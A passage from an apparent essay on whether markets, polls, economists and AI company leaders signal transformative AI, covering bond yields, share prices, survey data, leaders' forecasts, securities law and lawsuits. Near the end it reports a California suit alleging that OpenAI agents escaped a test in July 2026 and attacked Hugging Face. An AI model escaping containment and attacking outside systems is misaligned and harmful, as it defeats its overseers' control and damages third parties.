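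Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that real borrowing costs in major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade in August 2026. Economists disagree about why. Krugman (2026), in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds*, guesses that the main cause is the boom in AI investment, reinforced by inflation from the Iran war. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, says that American saving and investment data point "overwhelmingly" to the budget deficit. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), data-centre spending pushes rates up, but lower housing investment was offsetting this effect.

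Even if Krugman is right, the rise in interest rates would not show that investors expect transformative AI. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which raises rates whether or not the data centres pay off. Halperin says Meta alone sold a bond worth about $27 billion. The argument he makes with Chow and Mazlish depends mainly on a different mechanism, in which people save less because they expect AI to make them rich or kill them.

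Government debt also affects interest rates, so small changes in beliefs about AI can't be inferred from them. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate that long-term real rates rise by about 0.25 percentage points when the projected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. A deficit larger by 4% of GDP would therefore raise rates by about one point, as much as a 25% chance of transformative AI would add to the 30-year yield. The reply is that a confident forecast of explosive growth would raise rates by many points, too much for any plausible deficit to obscure.

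### Why share prices are harder to read

The share prices of AI companies partly reflect beliefs about AI, but they depend on much more than what AI can do. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. In November, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, the return on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. None of these worries was about AI's abilities, which were advancing quickly at the time.

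A company's share price depends on how much money AI will make, how much of it that company will keep, and what return investors demand. If competition drives down the price of AI, customers could gain enormously while developers earn little. The return investors demand matters just as much. If they want 8% a year from a company that pays out all its profits, and those profits grow by 4% a year, its shares are worth 1/(0.08 − 0.04), or 25 times, next year's profits. If investors start to demand 9%, the shares fall by a fifth, to 20 times profits, even though expectations about AI haven't changed.

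More capable AI can also make shares fall. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay describing a scenario in which AI replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Share prices fell at about the same time, and some people blamed the essay. Investors may therefore have sold shares in November because they feared AI would be unprofitable, and in February because they feared it would replace too many workers.

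Even the price of the whole stock market is ambiguous evidence. Extinction would make shares worthless, so a greater risk of it should lower their price. Faster growth raises future dividends but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If dividends grow as fast as the economy and we ignore risk, shares are worth 1/(*r* − *g*) times next year's dividends. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1.5, that is 50 times dividends if growth is 2% and 29 times if growth is 5%. With θ below 1, faster growth would raise the ratio. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction to model releases in either the S&P 500 index or the shares of the chip maker Nvidia.

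Companies' spending suggests faster growth than bonds do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that investment by the largest American technology firms, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected economic growth, though with great uncertainty. But a firm may also spend heavily to avoid losing customers to a rival, even if it doesn't expect the whole economy to grow faster.

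### Whether investors can bet on a distant outcome

Few traders can wait 30 years to be proved right. Someone who expects explosive growth can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less. If the 30-year real rate rose from 3% to 8%, a bond that makes its only payment after 30 years would lose about three-quarters of its value, so the possible profit is large. But the trader could lose money for years first, and few funds would tolerate that. Betting on extinction is even less attractive, since nobody would be alive to spend the winnings.

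A trader who bets that transformative AI will raise interest rates can profit once other investors start to expect it, even before it arrives. Rates also depend on ordinary saving. If millions of households expected to be rich by 2040, they could push rates up just by saving less now, without betting on bonds. But they may not think about AI when they decide how much to save.

In their original post, Chow and colleagues accepted that low rates could mean either that transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away or that investors were badly underestimating it. Interest rates alone cannot show which is true. Halperin leans towards the first explanation because markets are usually good at predicting. But investors have never had to price an event like this, so their general record is only weak evidence of how well they can predict it.

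Anyone who bet on higher long-term real rates when that post appeared in January 2023 would probably have made money by 2026. The profit would not show that the post's reasoning was right, because deficits, war or data centres may have pushed rates up.

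## Why the public and economists pay little attention

Most Americans worry about AI, but almost none of them name it as the country's most important problem. Economists write a good deal about AI, but mostly about the effects of existing systems. People who expect transformative AI soon tend to see this as neglect and have offered several explanations for it. Recent polls contradict some of these explanations, and others rest on little more than anecdote. There is also a serious argument that limited attention is justified.

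### Public concern and public priorities

In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast and 8% said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

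The public's fears extend beyond jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted the companies to slow down. Most respondents (86%) supported independent safety standards, even if the standards delayed development.

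Very few people mention AI when pollsters ask about the country in general. Every month Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and the closest is "advancement of computers/technology". The table combines figures from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* with figures for earlier months from Gallup (2026).

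| Problem named (2026) | January | February | April | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or poor leadership | 32% | 29% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Cost of living | 11% | 8% | 11% | 11% | 13% |
| Immigration | 10% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | 1% | under 0.5% | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| Unemployment | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Environment or climate change | under 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
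| Computers and technology | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | 1% |

In July, about three of the 1,200 people in the sample gave the technology answer. The September figure is higher, but by less than the margin of error. Gallup's four-point margin applies to shares near 50%, and for a share of 1% the margin is about 0.8 points.

Gallup may count some people who are worried about AI in other categories. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might say "unemployment", and Gallup might put an unusual answer under "other". But even if every answer in those two categories in September had been about AI, the total would have been at most 7%, still below immigration.

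Before the November midterm elections, voters also ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), about eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

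#### What the two kinds of question measure

Asking people about AI brings it to mind, and agreeing that it is worrying takes little effort. The question gave no date, so the 73% includes people who expect the danger in ten years and people who expect it in a hundred. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many Americans expect transformative AI soon.

Gallup's question has the opposite weakness, because it records what comes to mind first, which is usually something people are already living through. Climate change scored no higher than technology in September, and gun control scored lower, although many Americans have strong views on both. AI's score of 1% therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to it.

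The answers can change quickly once a problem arrives. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April. Mentions of economic problems rose from 38% in January 2008 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. If AI began to cause large and obvious harm, public attention could probably catch up within months, but some people think the important decisions have to be made before such harm occurs.

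AI already gets more attention where people can see its effects. EconoTimes mentions a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres became prominent in major political races. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. A forecaster who used only Gallup's monthly question would miss all of this, which may partly explain why forecasts of public concern about AI have looked too high.

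### How much economists study transformative AI

Economists' attention is harder to measure because nobody asks them Gallup's question. Counting papers that mention AI would not be enough, because this would include both a study of how a chatbot affects call-centre workers and a study of an economy without human workers, and only the second is about transformative AI.

Some economists have written about the subject. At a 2017 conference on the economics of AI, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones presented a paper on growth that included the possibility of an economic "singularity", in which growth accelerates without limit. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus worked out which signs should appear in economic statistics if such an acceleration were under way, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income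 going to capital. He found that most of the signs were missing.

In 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main network of academic economists in the United States, held a workshop on transformative AI. That same year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal published *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, which sets out nine broad challenges, including growth, income distribution and the concentration of power.

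Some very prominent economists work on transformative AI. But a research agenda mostly lists work still to be done, and a workshop shows only that a few dozen people are interested. Most published estimates of AI's effect on growth still treat it as a one-time shock, which leaves out the case that people who expect transformative AI care about most.

### Slow starts and weak products

In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser compares the reaction to AI with the reaction to Covid-19 in the first weeks of the pandemic. Many people dismissed the virus while cases were few, although exponential growth already pointed to a large outbreak. He thinks people make the same mistake when they see an AI system fail at a job and conclude that AI will not do that job for a long time, if ever.

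METR's time horizons show how this could happen. GPT-4's was three and a half minutes. Six doublings bring that to 3.7 hours, and a seventh brings it to 7.5 hours, about a working day. An employer who cares only whether AI can do a day's work would see it fail through six doublings and succeed after the seventh. Schrittwieser extrapolated METR's trend and expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by the middle of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in February.

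Psychologists have good evidence that people misjudge exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue a series of rapidly rising numbers, and most guessed far too low. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found the same error in Americans' estimates of coronavirus cases. When the researchers helped participants avoid the error, support for social distancing rose. Misjudging growth can therefore reduce support for precautions as well as make forecasts less accurate.

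Exponential growth bias fits the polls on AI less well. The public says by eight to one that AI is developing too fast rather than too slowly, so it has noticed the rapid progress. Nor does the bias easily explain economists' inattention, since they work with compound growth every day. It better explains why forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and company revenue than why voters name other problems. It also matters which quantity is growing exponentially. People agreed in February 2020 that infections mattered, but they disagree about whether a longer time horizon on software tasks means much for the rest of the economy.

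A related explanation is that most people have only tried weak AI products. In *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay that spread widely in February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer argued that free versions were far behind paid ones, so people who had tried AI once and found it unimpressive were judging old technology.

This explanation rests mostly on anecdote. A proper test would give the best models to a random sample of people for a month and then compare their expectations with everyone else's. The limited evidence available is against it. In Anthropic's surveys of August 2026, its own staff and American adults largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Using better tools also does not guarantee better judgement. The programmers in METR's first trial used good tools for months and still thought that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

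### Failed alarms and distrusted messengers

Forecasters have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and some people conclude that the latest warnings deserve no more attention than the earlier ones. *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (Scott Alexander, 2024) describes this as one of the most common arguments against worrying about AI. Alexander objects that a list of fears that didn't come true proves little, since anyone could make a similar list of fears that did.

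False alarms can make people careless. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings. Polls show no similar general decline in concern about AI since 2023, when researchers and company heads issued a series of warnings about human extinction and no catastrophe followed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Failed alarms may still have kept some people from becoming more worried.

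The split between liberals and conservatives suggests that politics now affects how people see the risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in another poll, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Three years earlier, the two groups had been about equally worried. AI's capabilities were the same for both groups, so they can't explain why only one group changed its mind.

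Another explanation is that the boldest claims come from people who stand to profit from them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that companies have strong reasons to overstate what their products can do. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot.

But distrust of AI leaders has not led people to dismiss the danger. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival. The two shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must both distrust AI leaders and share the worry. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll which also found that most Americans believe the leaders' warnings that AI could destroy humanity. People can distrust the leaders and still believe these warnings, because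 a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest. Someone who thinks the leaders are dishonest also has one more reason to fear what they are building.

Distrust of companies could still lead people to discount promises of rapid growth or cures for disease, because such promises benefit companies more obviously. Only 34% of Americans expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 53% expect more harm. These figures don't show whether people doubt that the benefits will exist or doubt that the benefits will reach them.

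### Sounding like science fiction

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people avoid the subject because they don't want to look foolish. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky wrote that a fire alarm helps mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and he expected no such signal before AGI.

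Nine years later, most Americans seem willing to say they are worried about AI. Ortutay and Sanders describe the fear that powerful AI could escape human control and hurt people as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. But admitting a worry to a pollster is easier than acting on it in front of colleagues, so the explanation could still apply in workplaces and parliaments.

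The evidence on why economists pay little attention is anecdotal. A young researcher may well fear that a hiring committee would consider a paper about explosive growth unserious. A leading journal did publish a paper by Nordhaus with "singularity" in its title, which shows that editors will print such work. But Nordhaus already had a secure reputation, so his example doesn't show that writing such a paper is safe for everyone.

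### What economists are trained to study

Economists rely mostly on data about past events, and there are no data on an economy in which AI can do nearly all work. Korinek has argued since at least 2023 that economists and governments should prepare for several scenarios, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years, instead of relying on a single forecast based on the past.

Professional rewards may strengthen the habit. George Akerlof, another Nobel laureate, argued in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that his discipline rewards precise work more than important work. Journals and hiring committees prefer questions that a researcher can answer with good data or a rigorous model, so important topics that suit neither get too little attention. Transformative AI fits this description, though Akerlof was not writing about AI. An economist can measure how much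 faster a chatbot makes a group of call-centre workers and publish the result within a couple of years, but it is much harder to estimate the effect of machines that do not yet exist.

A preference for measurable questions is the best-supported explanation for economists' inattention, though the support is indirect. It accounts for why they have published many studies of today's AI tools and few of an economy transformed by AI. It would also explain why Acemoglu uses a fixed list of tasks, which an economist can defend with data. But this preference doesn't by itself show that the neglected scenario is likely, since economists also publish little about unlikely events such as asteroid strikes.

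#### Disagreement or neglect

Many economists seem to have considered transformative AI and largely rejected it, so their training and incentives may matter less. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed had to think about rapid progress to answer, and they still expected modest effects, so inattention alone cannot explain their forecasts.

The topic does not look urgent to economists, given what they expect. Those who think even rapid AI progress would add only about a percentage point to growth have little reason to drop other work to study it. They would have good reason to if they expected rapid progress to cause explosive growth, even if they thought such progress was just as unlikely.

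More exposure to AI does not seem to change economic forecasts much either. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answer questions about AI every month, but their forecasts were almost the same as economists'. If economists' forecasts were low mainly because they had not been paying attention, the panel's should have been noticeably higher.

However, a forecaster can answer a question without having thought about it for long. Hardly anyone had modelled the scenario in detail before the survey, and respondents could easily base their answers on the historical growth rates shown beside the questions. Disagreement and neglect can coexist, since people rarely study an outcome closely once they have judged it unlikely to matter.

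### The case for limited attention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument that the public and economists are not missing much. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy a great deal, perhaps as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades.

They reach this view by separating several steps that people often treat as one. Researchers develop a new method, such as a better language model. Companies then turn it into reliable products, individuals try them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each step can only happen so fast, so developing methods faster does little to make organisations change sooner. Electricity, for example, was slow to raise factories' productivity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

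Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good accuracy, but in practice the tool missed two-thirds of cases. They also point out that counting users exaggerates how far a technology has spread. In one 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

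If they are right, it makes sense for voters to care more about prices and war than about AI, and for economists to study how firms adopt existing tools, because there should be time to respond to AI's effects as they appear. On this view, the public's fear for human survival is a bigger mistake than its failure to name AI as the main problem.

Events since 2025 support parts of the argument. Driverless taxis have spread much more slowly than experts predicted, even though the cars can drive themselves, and official statistics do not yet show a large effect on productivity. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are consistent with the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that methods would improve slowly. AI companies' revenue grew rapidly in 2025, which is harder to reconcile with their account, although it grew from a small base.

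The main objection to the comparison with electricity is that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption, which electricity could not do, by writing the software that connects it to a company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that regulators, customers and courts would still not act any faster, and that seems right for hospitals or taxis.

This argument is less convincing for AI research. An AI company can adopt its own tools without waiting for outside customers, and it doesn't need a licence to let them write code. If the first large effects come from AI speeding up its own development, they will appear inside a few companies, where voters and economists who study ordinary firms probably won't notice them early.

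## What AI company leaders predict and what they gain by it

The people who run AI companies see new models months before outsiders do, and many of them will become much richer if investors believe their forecasts. Their record of predicting dates is mixed. Elon Musk and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, named dates that were too early, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was about right in two predictions for 2026.

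### Predictions and outcomes

| Speaker | Made | Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | 2011 | Human-level AI: 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | 2018–2050 | Consistent so far |
| Musk | July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
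| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None | Cannot be shown wrong |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2025 | A Millennium Prize problem solved within "a year or year and a half" | July 2026 | Two months late, and by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed for code in general, disputed for Anthropic |
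| Amodei | March 2025 | AI "may" write "essentially all of the code" in a year | March 2026 | Did not happen |
| Altman | June 2025 | "Systems that can figure out novel insights" will "likely" arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Happened |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | About a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Altman | October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI has "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
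| Altman | October 2025 | "Plausible" that it has "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not yet due |

Musk's predictions are the clearest failures. AI can now prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but it still does poorly at much ordinary work, so it is not smarter than any human in a general sense. In January 2026 he said AI might become so by the end of the year, and would by 2027 at the latest. His predicted date has moved back about two years in five and a half years, compared with 16 years in eight for I. J. Good's.

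Whether Amodei's claim about code was right depends on whose code he meant. He made it at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, and did not limit it to his own company. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* counts it as a miss because later estimates at large companies were around 25% to 30%. Figures of that size were already circulating in the spring of 2025, so they are weak evidence about September. In October 2025 Amodei said that 90% was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. Ryan Greenblatt doubted even that narrower claim. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the claim was at least much closer to the truth there than in the rest of the economy.

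Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" more firmly in its policy recommendations to the White House than Amodei had in an essay five months earlier. Amodei used the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The recommendations cited his essay, but in them Anthropic wrote that it "expected" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The essay does not support the firmer wording, though the company may have learned something in between.

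Altman's forecast of "novel insights" is the company leaders' most successful prediction. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in May 2026, and many larger results followed. The thousands of AI researchers surveyed in 2023, most of whom, unlike Altman, had no stake in the outcome, had wrongly expected AI to take until around 2050 to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Altman had two more years of evidence than they did, and probably also knew about work that outsiders had not seen. A month after he wrote, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

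#### The research intern

In October 2025, Altman called the automated research intern and the later researcher the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal for the intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At a company event on 29 September, Altman announced, "We now have an AI research intern", according to Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026).

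OpenAI set this goal, defined it and measured the result itself, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had succeeded "according to its own metrics". The published data are less impressive than the word "intern" might suggest. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If a three-day task consists of four such stretches, each with an independent 50% chance of needing help, only one task in 16 would succeed without any. Human interns also need help, and OpenAI's definition allows for it by including human direction.

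Some evidence supports the claim. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. Brown is talking about his own employer's model, but METR's independent estimate that leading models can complete week-long software tasks makes his answer believable. The prediction is best judged as correct but easy to meet.

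#### What a list of misses leaves out

Keenable lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people since 1950. Musk made six of them, including that there would be a million robotaxis by 2020, and Amodei and Altman made two each. Only two of the 44 were too pessimistic.

The list includes only misses, so it cannot show how often leaders are right. Like any list of expired dates, it also makes forecasters look over-eager. Even Legg is on it for thinking that human-level AI was possible by 2018, though he had given that only a 10% chance.

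### What bold forecasts bring in

Training a leading model costs so much that companies need investors who expect a far larger market than today's. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI builds better AI. An investor who thinks this is decades away has little reason to pay Anthropic's asking price.

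Forecasts also help companies recruit staff, win customers and gain government support. A researcher choosing between a university and an AI company may prefer the company if its head says the most important work in history will happen there within three years. Customers who hear that AI will soon do most office work may sign a contract now to avoid falling behind. A government that expects a decisive technology by 2027 is more likely to approve power plants and help the industry compete with China. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, writes that President Trump has encouraged rapid development for this reason and has so far let the companies police themselves.

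Warnings of danger can serve some of the same purposes, because saying that a product might end civilisation also implies that it is powerful. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, argued in 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to get rules that would burden open-source competitors. Ng invests in AI start-ups, so he has an interest in lighter rules.

### What modest forecasts avoid

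A company that predicts mass unemployment or loss of control over AI gives legislators a reason to act. It may also alarm customers and neighbours, and most Americans already oppose having a data centre in their community. Modest forecasts carry less of this risk and make it easier to tell regulators that existing safeguards are sufficient.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a case in which a low estimate of AI ability suited the company. In early 2026 Anthropic had to assess whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model could automate research, a finding that would have meant a higher level of risk. Most of the usual tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. METR noted that one of the 16 had never directly said that the chance of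 such a replacement within three months was below 50%.

A company can thus make bold predictions about 2030 and modest claims about the model it is releasing next week. These positions are compatible and each may be sincere, but together they would also suit a company that wanted both investment and permission to sell.

### Securities law

American law treats a forecast in an interview differently from one in a share offering. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contained an important falsehood or omission, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies if meaningful warnings accompany them, but it excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering.

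In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company may still be liable if it does not hold the opinion, or if it conceals facts that undermine the basis an investor would expect the opinion to have. A chief executive who honestly expects AGI by 2030 may therefore say so, but would be taking a risk if the company's own researchers had advised otherwise.

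Regulators have mostly pursued claims about the present. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for saying they used AI in ways they did not. It is much harder to show that a forecast for 2030 was dishonest.

These rules reward companies for listing every danger they can think of. The risk section of Anthropic's offering runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic's section includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills calls the warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's statements for years, thinks the document plays the danger down "quite a lot" so that the company will sound normal. Both can be right, because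 Mills compares the document with other companies' offerings and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Neither the length nor the tone is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, since lawyers add warnings to protect the company.

### Contracts that depended on AGI

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft once gave both companies a direct financial interest in when AGI arrives. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in return for rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI existed. The board could therefore have limited Microsoft's rights by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed to define AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit.

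In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to declare their own AGI milestones, and proposed economic growth of 10% as a better test. He had a commercial reason to want a test that OpenAI could not pass just by declaring success. The test was also reasonable, and closer to the meaning of transformative AI than most definitions of AGI.

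A new agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft in October 2025 required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, much as forecasters may appoint an outside judge to resolve a question. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, whether or not AGI came first. The contract's history is a reason to ask what any executive who announces AGI would gain by it, and which definition applies.

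### The lawsuit built on leaders' warnings

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or releasing new frontier models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to halt unlawful or unfair business practices. They list five such practices, including developing AGI and AI that improves itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

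Much of the argument in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of statements by the AI industry. The table lists some of these statements and what each speaker had at stake at the time.

| Statement | Date | Speaker's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Musk compares developing AI to "summoning the demon" | October 2014 | Ran Tesla and had invested in AI companies |
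| Altman calls superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | February 2015 | Ran a start-up investor, before OpenAI existed |
| Musk says AI could cause "civilization destruction" | April 2023 | Had set up the AI company xAI a month earlier |
| Google DeepMind describes AGI by 2030 as plausible and potentially catastrophic | April 2025 | A leading developer |
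| Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | September 2025 | Ran Anthropic |
| Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe | November 2026 | Was preparing to sell shares |

The plaintiffs agree with the leaders' warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that Public Citizen, one of the four plaintiffs, has also called the industry's warnings hypocritical because the same companies spent years opposing regulation.

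The quotations are weak evidence about timelines. Most are about how dangerous AI could be, and only Google DeepMind's gives a date. Amodei gives a 25% probability of disaster but no deadline, so nobody can ever score his forecast.

The suit may nevertheless change what leaders say. Executives could once gain a reputation for candour by issuing warnings, at little risk. Now their lawyers know that plaintiffs will collect each warning. Reassuring the public has become risky too. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state sues OpenAI over a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. Both suits rely on the same section of California law,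 so a company can be sued under it whether it has warned the public or reassured it. Companies may be safest saying less, which would leave outsiders with fewer forecasts to check.

### Telling interest from belief

Nobody can observe what an executive believes, but several kinds of evidence bear on it.

#### Views held before there was money in them

Altman published his warning in February 2015, before he had a stake in OpenAI. The company's nonprofit parent was incorporated on 8 December that year, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). He therefore did not invent the danger to promote OpenAI. This timing supports his belief that superhuman AI would be dangerous, but not his later predictions about when it will arrive, because he gave no date in 2015.

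Legg is the better case for dates. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his forecast of human-level AI unchanged, with an average date of 2028. In 2023 he traced the view back to about 2001, nine years before he helped to found DeepMind. The 2001 date rests on his memory, but the written record shows the same forecast in 2011 and 2023. Between those years, DeepMind grew from a small start-up into a central part of Google, and his financial interest grew enormously, but this does not seem to have changed his forecast. He may, however, have helped to found an AI company because he already held this view.

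Scepticism needs the same scrutiny. When Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, he argued that language models would not lead to human-level AI, even though Meta was spending billions of dollars on them. He later left to start a company that pursues a different approach, so he now gains if others agree with him. But he made the same argument when it was inconvenient, so his new interest is a poor reason to dismiss it.

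#### Views kept after leaving

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth by refusing, although OpenAI later withdrew the threat to take them. He continued to predict AGI within a few years, including in *AI 2027*. Hope of raising OpenAI's share price cannot explain those later predictions. He has since become well known for short timelines, which gives him a reputation to protect, but in 2025 he moved his predicted dates later when progress looked slow.

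Not everyone who leaves holds such views. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left in the same year, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. People who leave also aren't typical employees. Some leave because they disagree with the company, and others start rival firms and so exchange one stake for another. The cases show that people can keep short timelines without a salary from an AI company, but not how many employees would do so.

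#### Answers from ordinary staff

Employees answering a survey have less reason to try to impress people than a chief executive speaking in public, especially if they are anonymous. But anonymous employees still own shares and take pride in their work. Anonymity also doesn't stop the company from choosing whom to ask and which answers to publish. The 16 employees in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 were judging a question that affected the release of their own product. METR's access to the details was a better safeguard than surveying staff instead of executives.

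#### Actions that cost something

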